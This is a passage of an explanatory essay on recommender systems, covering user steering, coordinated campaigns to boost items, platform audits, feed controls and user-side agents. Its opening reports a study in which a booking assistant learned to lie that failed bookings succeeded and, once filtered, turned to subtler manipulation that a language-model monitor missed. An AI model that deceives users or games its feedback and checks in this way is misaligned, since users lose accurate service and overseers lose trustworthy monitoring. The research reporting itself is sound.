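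Making refusal harder has the same effect. A platform could move the "Not interested" button into a menu or require several refusals before the feed changes. If half of the 20% then gave up, priming would again earn 1.23. Neither change would be worth making if everyone were passive. Both would also hurt people who only wanted better recommendations.

Manipulation can become harder to notice without anyone planning it. Williams and colleagues also trained a booking assistant whose tool for making bookings always failed. The assistant learned to avoid negative feedback by telling users that their booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. In one example, it questioned a trip to New York because of the weather. Users who punish only the manipulation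 they notice could have the same effect as the filter, pushing a recommender towards manipulation they don't notice.

Users who understand how a system learns can also misuse it. Williams and colleagues warn that people could deliberately use their feedback to train a model to behave harmfully with their own profile. Other users might not notice, since the model would behave normally with them.

### Why more control may not be enough

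Giving users more control over their feeds is one response to these problems. Sceptics reply that few people change their settings, and that those who do can choose only among options the recommender has already selected, largely using other people's data. Some harms may also build up so slowly that users never connect them with the feed.

The small number of active users matters less if the recommender has to treat everyone the same. In the one-period version of the priming example, active users can protect everyone else if they make up a seventh of all users. But a recommender that adapts to each person can give active users what they ask for without changing anyone else's feed. More control then improves only the active users' feeds, and it may help the recommender tell active users from the rest.

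In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest three kinds of regulation, which correspond to different premises of the argument. Telling people how platforms use their data would help them notice manipulation. Supporting new competitors would make it easier to leave a platform. Limiting the data that companies collect would address the weakest premise most directly, by making it harder to target individuals. It would also make recommendations less useful, since platforms can use the same data to learn what people like and how to exploit them.

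In their advertising model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms only partly protects naive users, who overestimate how informative adverts are and so value plans that are full of them. A competitor with fewer adverts would have trouble attracting the people who would benefit most. They also find that a tax on digital advertising revenue can improve welfare, even if naive users don't recognise their mistake.

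Independent testing could help users who don't protect themselves, but average scores can miss harm to a small group, as they did in the therapy experiment. Williams and colleagues found that when another language model checked conversations like those used in training, it could often recognise openly harmful replies but was less reliable with subtle manipulation. Only the company that trains the system can run this check, because outsiders don't have the conversations.

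## Users who act together to change what is recommended

A recommender that adapts to each person can avoid manipulating people who object while still manipulating everyone else. Objectors might achieve more by coordinating, because one person's clicks also affect what other people see. The users in this section intend these effects, which in earlier sections were by-products of people managing their own feeds.

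### How one user's clicks change another's feed

Collaborative filtering predicts a person's tastes from those of people with similar records. Suppose ten people have watched the same cooking videos as Ben, and four of them liked a video about fermentation. A simple system would put Ben's chance of liking it at 40%. If a fifth person in this group likes the video, the estimate rises to 50%, although Ben has done nothing.

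Matrix factorisation applies this idea to a table of users and items. Most of the table is empty, and the system fills it in by assuming that a few patterns of taste explain nearly all the ratings. This works badly for unusual tastes. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata describe ten users and ten items, where two of the users each like a single item that nobody else likes. If those 2 of the 100 possible ratings are missing, the simplest way to complete the table gives both items a zero for everyone.

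Some TikTok users who noticed that the platform rarely promoted books by marginalised authors tried to correct this by interacting more with those authors' content. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey of 100 people, 57 thought that their interactions affected other people's recommendations. Twenty had interacted with something to spread it, mostly to help sources they liked or morally supported. Twenty had avoided interacting with something so that it would spread less, eight of them because they thought it was harmful.

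### A model of activists

In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the recommender keeps only taste patterns whose strength (singular value) is above a threshold α. It then shows each user the item with the highest estimated rating and breaks ties in favour of popular items. Majority and minority users have no tastes in common, and every majority pattern is above the threshold while every minority pattern is below it. If everyone rates honestly, majority users get their favourites and minority users get popular items they don't like.

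The activists are majority users. They pick a minority item whose fans like no other item, and each activist rates it η instead of their honest 0.

In a hypothetical example, 100 popular shows have 50 fans each, and nine people like only a poetry podcast. Everyone rates their favourite 1 and everything else 0. The strength of an item's pattern is the square root of its number of fans, about 7.1 for each show and 3 for the podcast. With a threshold of 5, the recommender ignores any item with 25 or fewer fans, including the podcast.

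Now 50 activists, each a fan of a different show, rate the podcast 0.7. Their ratings add 50 × 0.7² = 24.5 to its squared strength of 9, but overlap with the shows they like reduces the total slightly.

| Activists | Squared strength of the weakest pattern | What the podcast's fans get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | A popular show |
| 30 fans of different shows | 23.2 | A popular show |
| 50 fans of different shows | 32.1 | The podcast |
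| 50 fans of the same comedy | 5.8 | The comedy |

The last row shows why activists need varied tastes. If they all like the same comedy, the recommender merges the podcast and the comedy into one pattern and shows the comedy to the podcast's fans.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign succeeds if η is lower than the rating any majority user gives their favourite, and

α² < min(σ², η²N + F) − η√n × A.

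Here σ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, N the number of activists, F the sum of the squared honest ratings of the boosted item, n the number of popular items, and A the highest total rating that the activists give to any one popular item. With 50 varied activists, the right side is 33.5 − 7 = 26.5, just above the required 25. The limit on η ensures that the activists aren't recommended the podcast themselves.

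The paper also provides an algorithm for choosing η. The algorithm requires the recommender's threshold and several facts about the population's tastes. Activists would have to estimate these, but Fedorova and colleagues prove that small enough errors do no harm.

### Is nobody worse off?

In the example, nine people get something they like and everyone else's recommendation is as good as before. The activists gain nothing for themselves, so they have a reason to join only if they care about the podcast's fans.

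The model also assumes that users lose nothing by joining, although real activists have to spend time on content they don't enjoy. If each of the 50 lost more than 0.18 this way, their total loss would exceed the nine fans' total gain.

The model also doesn't allow negative ratings. Minority users outside the campaign may receive the boosted item instead of a popular one. Because they rate both at zero, this is no loss in the model, even if they would find one of them upsetting. When Fedorova and colleagues allow tastes to overlap, their guarantee covers only total welfare, and some minority users may get a worse recommendation than before.

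The model also fixes the ratings of the item's fans. If the nine fans could exaggerate by rating the podcast 2, its squared strength would be 36 and they would need no help. Help from other users matters most where a platform limits how much one person's enthusiasm can count.

The researchers tested a looser version of the strategy on data from Goodreads, a site where people record and rate books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick which two of four young-adult books a user had shelved. To simulate a campaign, they took 80% of the users who had shelved one of the most popular books and replaced one of each user's choices with a book by one of ten little-known authors. They also added an older book by at least one of these authors to each of these users' histories.

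The researchers then tested the models on people who really had shelved one of the ten books, with two books by popular authors as the alternatives. The model picked the little-known book in 47 of 149 cases without the campaign and in 145 with the lightest version of it.

Recommendations became less accurate for other readers. The share of all test users for whom both choices were right fell from 66.9% to 64.8%, or by about 450 of 21,310 people. Fedorova and colleagues call the loss minimal because they also count half-right answers, and by that measure it was at most 0.2 percentage points. The main test also included only people who wanted the promoted books. The altered data almost always treated these books as correct answers, so the model may have learned to choose them for anyone. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the people they need.

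### Promoting a song with playlists

Much smaller groups can succeed if they know where to act. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who each add the same new song to one of their playlists. The fans targeted a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest the next songs for a playlist. The researchers trained it on a million Spotify playlists, and the fans controlled between 10 and 20,000 of them.

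The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so it matters where fans place the new song. Almost half of the songs in the data appear only once. If a fan puts the new song right after the rarest song in their playlist, that single example may be most of the model's data on what follows the rare song. Larger groups do better by placing the new song just before a popular one, which concentrates their effort on similar contexts.

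Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success by amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model suggested the song divided by the share of playlists that the fans had changed. When fans changed about 250 playlists, amplification reached 25. The model suggested the song 40 times as often as an average song with the same number of appearances, but still for only about one playlist in 160. When they changed 20,000 playlists, amplification was about 10, and the model suggested the song for a fifth of all playlists. Placing the song at a fixed position near the start had almost no effect.

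The fans' strategy did little harm to others. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of playlists, the new song displaced a relevant suggestion in less than 15% of the cases where it appeared. The losses were spread over artists of all levels of popularity, and the fans' own suggestions stayed as accurate as before. However, these results are for one song in an offline test. If many groups tried this at once, they could interfere with each other. In the experiments of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group could cancel out another's effect, and it was hard to predict which strategies would conflict.

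### The same methods for other ends

These methods work the same way whether or not the cause is good. If the podcast in the example promoted a dangerous diet, welfare in the model would still rise, because the podcast's nine fans want it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that famous artists could use their strategy to become even more dominant, as could anyone who controls many playlists.

Coordinated content can also reach people who never asked for it. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated accounts that work together to push chosen items into other users' recommendations. When the recommender ranked items by popularity, the campaign raised the chosen items' share of the slots shown to ordinary users by 47 percentage points on music data and 14 on film data. The campaign had practically no effect when the recommender picked items at random.

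A collaborative filtering model was harder to manipulate. Fake profiles had almost no effect at injection rates of up to 15%, and gained about 3.5% of the slots at 25%. Profiles that interacted only with the promoted item had almost no effect at any injection rate, so to succeed, fake accounts also needed a history with other items, which real activists already have.

Whether a campaign helps others depends largely on whom the extra attention reaches. In *Influencer Cartels*, Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar (2024) studied groups of Instagram influencers who like and comment on each other's posts to raise their advertising income. Instagram's algorithm then shows the posts to more people. In groups limited to one topic, the added engagement came from accounts with similar interests, and an advertiser who paid the price of natural engagement would get 60–85% of its value. In groups open to any topic,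 the advertiser would get 3–18%.

Platforms try to filter out coordinated behaviour. Instagram has shut down groups with hundreds of thousands of members. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, report that the Chinese platform Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list after fans repeatedly crowded out public news. Melon, a South Korean music service, stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push their idols up the charts.

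Filters based on timing or similarity can't distinguish a campaign for neglected authors from one for a harmful product. They can also stop a campaign without catching everyone in it. The podcast campaign needs at least 35 of its 50 activists, so a platform can stop it by discounting 16 of them.

### Free riders

The podcast's fans benefit without doing anything. The model's activists intend this, but it also weakens their own reason to take part. The campaign needs 35 activists, so if there are 50, up to 15 can quit without changing the result. If taking part requires even a little effort, each would do better to leave it to the others. With exactly 35, every activist is needed and has a reason to stay. But if nobody has started, one person acting alone achieves nothing, so a campaign that everyone would welcome may never begin.

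The economist Mancur Olson argued that this problem gets worse as groups grow. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) contrasts his pessimism with later research on critical mass, which found that a committed core can draw in many others. Pop fans seem to fit this description. Xiao and colleagues spent two years observing 43 core fans from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who worked out how algorithms behave and set tasks that huge numbers of ordinary fans carried out. Attachment to an idol gives these fans a motive that people annoyed by their feeds may lack.

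Influencers solve the problem by excluding free riders. In the groups that Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied, members had to like and comment on at least the last five posts by others before submitting their own, and software enforced the rule. Activists can't exclude free riders when they want to help people outside the group.

### Power over content or over the recommender

Boosting changes which items a recommender promotes, and to whom, but it doesn't change the recommender's goal and may even serve it. In Fedorova and colleagues' model, the campaign benefits a platform that wants accurate recommendations. It also benefits a platform that counts engagement, because the activists add their own. A recommender that profits from changing people's tastes would still do so after the campaign, with better data on the minority.

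Users can put pressure on the company that runs a recommender by withholding their data together. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes such "data strikes", in which people stop using a service, block its tracking or have their past data deleted. Deletion works only if the company also retrains or deletes the models that learned from that data.

A strike could in principle overcome a recommender's ability to treat objectors differently from other users. In the priming example from the previous section, a recommender that can identify objectors can prime everyone else, raising their later clicks from 0.6 to 0.9 per period. Suppose the objectors threaten to leave for good unless it stops priming altogether. If they make up a share s of users, the recommender gets an average of 0.9(1 − s) clicks per original user per period if it continues priming and 0.6 if it stops. Over a long enough horizon,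 stopping produces more clicks once s exceeds one third, the same limit as when the recommender can't tell users apart.

However, the threat has to be believable, and the objectors would be giving up feeds that already serve them well for the sake of strangers. They also can't see other people's feeds, so they would struggle to check whether the priming had stopped. Each would be tempted to leave the strike to others. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) proposes an organisation that represents users and coordinates when they withdraw their attention from services with manipulative practices. Such an organisation could make the threat more believable, but it would still need evidence of what the recommender does to people who haven't noticed.

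## Whether steering works on real platforms, and which tools help

People can steer a feed, alone or together, only if the platform's software responds to what they do. Researchers test this by running accounts that behave alike except in one respect and comparing their feeds.

### Watching, skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

Kaplan and colleagues ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. Each account searched for one topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting each came to fill 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. When accounts skipped everything, cooking filled 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

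To find out what reverses this, the researchers copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts by replaying the data the app sends to TikTok. They then tested different ways of treating cooking videos, each on two of the new accounts.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

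In the last row, viewing time suggested interest but the button suggested the opposite, and TikTok followed the button. The recommender in Shirali's model would have ignored the button because these accounts kept watching. This is good evidence that a real platform sometimes acts on a user's request when it conflicts with their engagement, at least over 200 videos.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran the comparison five times for each of the three topics. "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the two did about equally well in the others. But users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button.

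In the final phase, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and went back to watching videos on it. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account then got significantly more of these videos than a matching account that kept rejecting the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

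TikTok can get the same viewing data from users who want rejected videos back and users who don't. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking would want the videos back, but someone who rejected betting videos to stop gambling and gave in one evening would not.

The test accounts behaved more simply than real users. They had one interest, never liked or followed anything, and did not replace the unwanted topic with a new one. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that a statistically clear reduction can still disappoint users, so their results don't contradict people who complain that the button doesn't work.

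### Signals that may not arrive

Audits of TikTok disagree about which signals matter most. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that follows had the most influence, then viewing time, then likes. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated such tests in January and February 2025 and found that viewing time had overtaken follows and that likes helped only when they formed a consistent pattern.

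TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or it may not have registered the likes and follows. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the records that TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing history was almost exactly right, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. Liking videos on the website may therefore have no effect on a person's feed.

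Users also can't easily tell whether a click worked. In the 2025 tests, two accounts that behaved identically got feeds whose hashtags overlapped by only about 10% on average, compared with 35% in Boeker and Urman's study. With so much random variation, a user who likes a jazz video and then sees two more can easily mistake a coincidence for an effect of the like.

Even a very skilled user may have little influence over the videos that TikTok does not personalise. *AutoLike* (2025), which describes an automated tool for auditing TikTok, cites an analysis of data donated by real users in which 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised.

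### Two verdicts on the same YouTube button

Two studies of YouTube produced very different estimates for its "Not interested" button. In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an experiment in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Mozilla randomly varied which of YouTube's own controls the button activated. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

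According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One volunteer removed a video about the medical effects of eating cookie dough from their history, but similar medical stories were still appearing three months later.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts to test ways of getting rid of unwanted recommendations. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used one method to try to clear it from the recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

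The difference between 11% and 88% probably has more to do with how the studies used the button than with any change at YouTube. Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed it repeatedly on a single topic and did nothing to contradict those presses. Mozilla's volunteers had varied histories and kept using YouTube normally. Mozilla also looked for videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues measured how much of the homepage a whole topic took up. The 88% is closer to what a persistent user could achieve, and the 11% is closer to what people get from occasional use.

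In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of participants didn't know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which means that more than half of all participants had not. Those who knew about the button rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

### What a recommender can learn in a week

These audits measure how quickly a feed changes but rarely follow it for long. Luo and colleagues tracked people for two months after a sleep-reminder campaign that ran on a Chinese short-video platform from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until a user had received one. A typical user gets about 400 recommendations a day, so the campaign directly changed very few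 of them.

During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.2% higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their model, a recommender changes its policy only when new evidence is strong enough, and ordinary viewing did not provide enough. The boosted clips produced reactions that the recommender would not otherwise have recorded. Afterwards, the feed shifted most towards categories popular with fans of celebrity content. Games, for example, rose from 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%, while the shares of music and cars fell.

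The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign had a lasting effect, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on each person reached by the boost must have been very large. Luo and colleagues put it at 93% more night-time use, which is a lot for one clip of under 30 seconds. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day, so part of the shift between categories may reflect more viewing at night. The researchers expected recommendations to change most for people with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity content, but the differences between exposure groups were not statistically significant.

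They considered whether the clips had made people like the app more in general. The campaign had no measurable effect on viewing of live streams, which weren't boosted. This is evidence against that idea but doesn't rule it out.

The experiment suggests that if a user changes their behaviour for a week, the effect could last after they stop, particularly if they reveal a taste that the recommender had little chance to discover. Searching for and watching gardening videos for a week creates much the same kind of evidence as the campaign did. If Luo and colleagues' model is right, concentrating the effort in one week should work better than spreading it over two months, because weak signals may never trigger an update.

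Avoiding a topic for a week is different because it reduces engagement, whereas a new interest increases it and gives the platform a reason to keep recommending that interest. The TikTok tests show that an avoided topic often returns when the user starts watching it again. The campaign also changed what people saw, whereas a user can only react to the feed or search. A lasting effect may also be one the user didn't want, since a week of watching videos at 3 a.m. with the flu could have a lasting effect on recommendations too.

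### Topic lists and written requests

Platforms increasingly let users say what they want to see. Meta's main tool, "Your Algorithm", shows people the topics its software has inferred from their activity and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram extended the tool to its main feed in June 2026, as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026). In October, Facebook began accepting written prompts describing what people want in their Feed and in Reels, its short-video section, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Meta's *User Control* also lists custom feeds on Threads, which show posts on chosen topics or from chosen people.

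Meta still decides what users can ask for. Instagram's tool doesn't let them request more posts from accounts they already follow (Bell, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, 2026). Later in June, Instagram tested more ways to reach the tool, but Hutchinson observed that the changes left out some of users' biggest requests (*Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, 2026).

Written requests could let users steer with hardly any foresight, provided the platform follows them. A sentence can convey as much as a long series of refusals without using up any recommendations.

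A control's usefulness also depends on how long its effect lasts. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when a user adds an interest on Facebook, Meta gives the topic extra weight only for a limited period. Similarly, Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quoted the company in 2022 as saying that "Show more" and "Show less" would temporarily change a post's ranking score.

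A temporary boost shows the user more of a topic for a while, and the recommender collects data on how they react. If someone asks for woodworking and enjoys it, their viewing will support the request after the boost ends. But if they ask for lectures and keep watching celebrity gossip, their viewing will count against it. A temporary boost is therefore more useful to people whose requests match their habits than to those who want help resisting their habits.

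Requests are also scarce compared with clicks. Meta (2022) explained that its engineers had relatively few "Show more" and "Show less" responses to train a model on, but billions of likes and other interactions. A rare signal can still have a lot of influence, but only if the recommender's designers choose to weight it heavily.

The tests of TikTok and YouTube don't cover these newer controls, so the evidence that Meta obeys them comes mostly from Meta's own description. Kaplan and colleagues' method could test this properly. Researchers would copy one account several times, request less of a topic on some of the copies while continuing to watch it, and check whether the topic came back after a few weeks.

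### Resets and keyword filters

TikTok also lets users refresh their feed, which clears earlier personalisation and gives them something like a cold start. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this feature, but their results from new accounts suggest how long a fresh start might last. After 25 search results and 200 videos, almost half the feed was about one topic. On the Chinese platform in Luo and colleagues' experiment, 200 videos is half a day's recommendations. A reset therefore gives users a brief chance to change what they are recommended, but if they watch the same things as before, their old feed will probably soon return.

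In theory, deliberate behaviour is most valuable in this early period, because the recommender has no long history to weigh against it. A reset also removes information the user was happy to share, so someone who wants to stop seeing one topic has to teach the recommender all their other interests again.

Keyword filters are more precise. A user lists words, and TikTok leaves out videos that contain them in their text. The filter applies a rule instead of estimating what the user will watch, so it should still work if the user goes back to watching such videos. But it misses videos on the same topic that aren't labelled with those words. Kaplan and colleagues didn't identify topics by hashtag in their study because many videos have none and some creators use coded terms to avoid restrictions.

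### Feeds without profiling

European law lets users of large platforms opt out of personalised recommendations. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms can meet this requirement with a list of locally popular videos or with posts from followed accounts in order of time.

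Unlike a control that a platform offers voluntarily, this duty applies even if it lowers engagement. But a legal right to a different feed is of limited use if the app keeps switching back. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands and to preserve the user's choice.

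Platforms have a financial reason to make such feeds hard to find. Luo and colleagues cite experiments in which people either left Facebook or switched to a chronological feed, and usage and engagement fell by around 20% to 50%. That range combines both changes, so it doesn't show the effect of the chronological feed alone.

Users have no reason to steer a feed without profiling, because skipping a song or a video doesn't affect what comes next. But such a feed may be much less useful, as the three Xiaohongshu users who switched off personalisation found. The option protects people who care more about having a feed that can't adapt to their weaknesses than about having one that finds things they like.

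### Agents that filter and click

Software that works for the user could avoid some of these compromises. It can filter a feed after the platform has chosen the content, or operate the user's account to change what the platform chooses.

A filter can work without the recommender's cooperation. Kaplan and colleagues built part of one for their audit, to choose which videos their accounts would watch. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, each video's description, hashtags and related text. It identified 79% of the cooking videos, and 97% of the videos it labelled as cooking were labelled correctly. If a filter with that accuracy removed cooking videos from a feed where they made up 30.5% of the total, they would still make up about 8.5% of the remaining videos. Newer models should do better, especially if they can process the video as well as the text.

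But a filter can only remove things, so if a platform never selects a good gardening video, hiding twenty bad ones won't make one appear. The platform may also record the hidden videos as skipped, in which case the filter steers the feed whether or not the user intended it to.

The audits show that an agent could technically go further and do the clicking itself. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts recognised a topic, watched videos about it and pressed "Not Interested" without a person present. With their copying method, TikTok even personalised the copies' feeds based on videos that those accounts had never played.

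If an agent refuses tempting items overnight and the platform's recommendations still reflect those refusals in the morning, the user could benefit at any time horizon while giving up almost nothing. They also wouldn't have to resist the items themselves. But the effect may not last if the user then spends the morning watching what the agent rejected.

Platforms have reasons to stop this. The software that prevents fake accounts from promoting products also catches agents acting for real people. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their audit, and they found another 15 bans afterwards. In Italy the bans came so quickly that the audit couldn't go ahead. Some of the bans may have resulted from faulty proxy servers, which made accounts appear to be in the wrong country, so an agent on someone's own phone might be less likely to be banned. But that person would risk losing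 a real account, with its contacts and history.

Another problem is that if millions of agents refused videos without any effort from anyone, platforms would have good reason to give refusals less weight. Refusals are informative partly because people seldom bother to fake them.

### Foresight from another learning system

An agent could supply foresight that its user lacks by doing tasks that people do badly while scrolling. It could record how the feed changes over six months, test which signals the platform responds to, and warn the user when a topic is taking over.

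Planning ahead is useful only if the agent has learned the right goal. If it learns its goal from the user's approval, it has the same incentive to change the user's opinions as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, and better planning would only make it more reliable at finding opportunities to do so.

The user would then have a reason to steer the agent. Someone who read a celebrity story out of curiosity might not tell the agent they enjoyed it, for fear of getting more like it. They would be managing two learning systems, and they might understand the agent no better than the feed.

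Fixed written instructions avoid part of this problem. An agent told to block betting videos until the user changes the rule gains nothing by making the user want betting videos. But the rule will stay in place even when the user's tastes change for good reasons, unless the agent asks about it from time to time. Asking gives the agent some influence again, because how it asks can affect the answer.

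It also matters who owns the agent. A user can replace an independent agent without losing their account, and a company that charges a subscription for one doesn't earn more when its customers watch more videos. Facebook's written prompts offer some of the convenience of an agent, but the company that interprets them also sells the adverts in the feed. A conversation can reveal more about a person than a list of clicks, including what they are trying to resist. An agent protects its user by keeping this information from the platform, whose recommender could otherwise use it to find the people who are easiest to influence.
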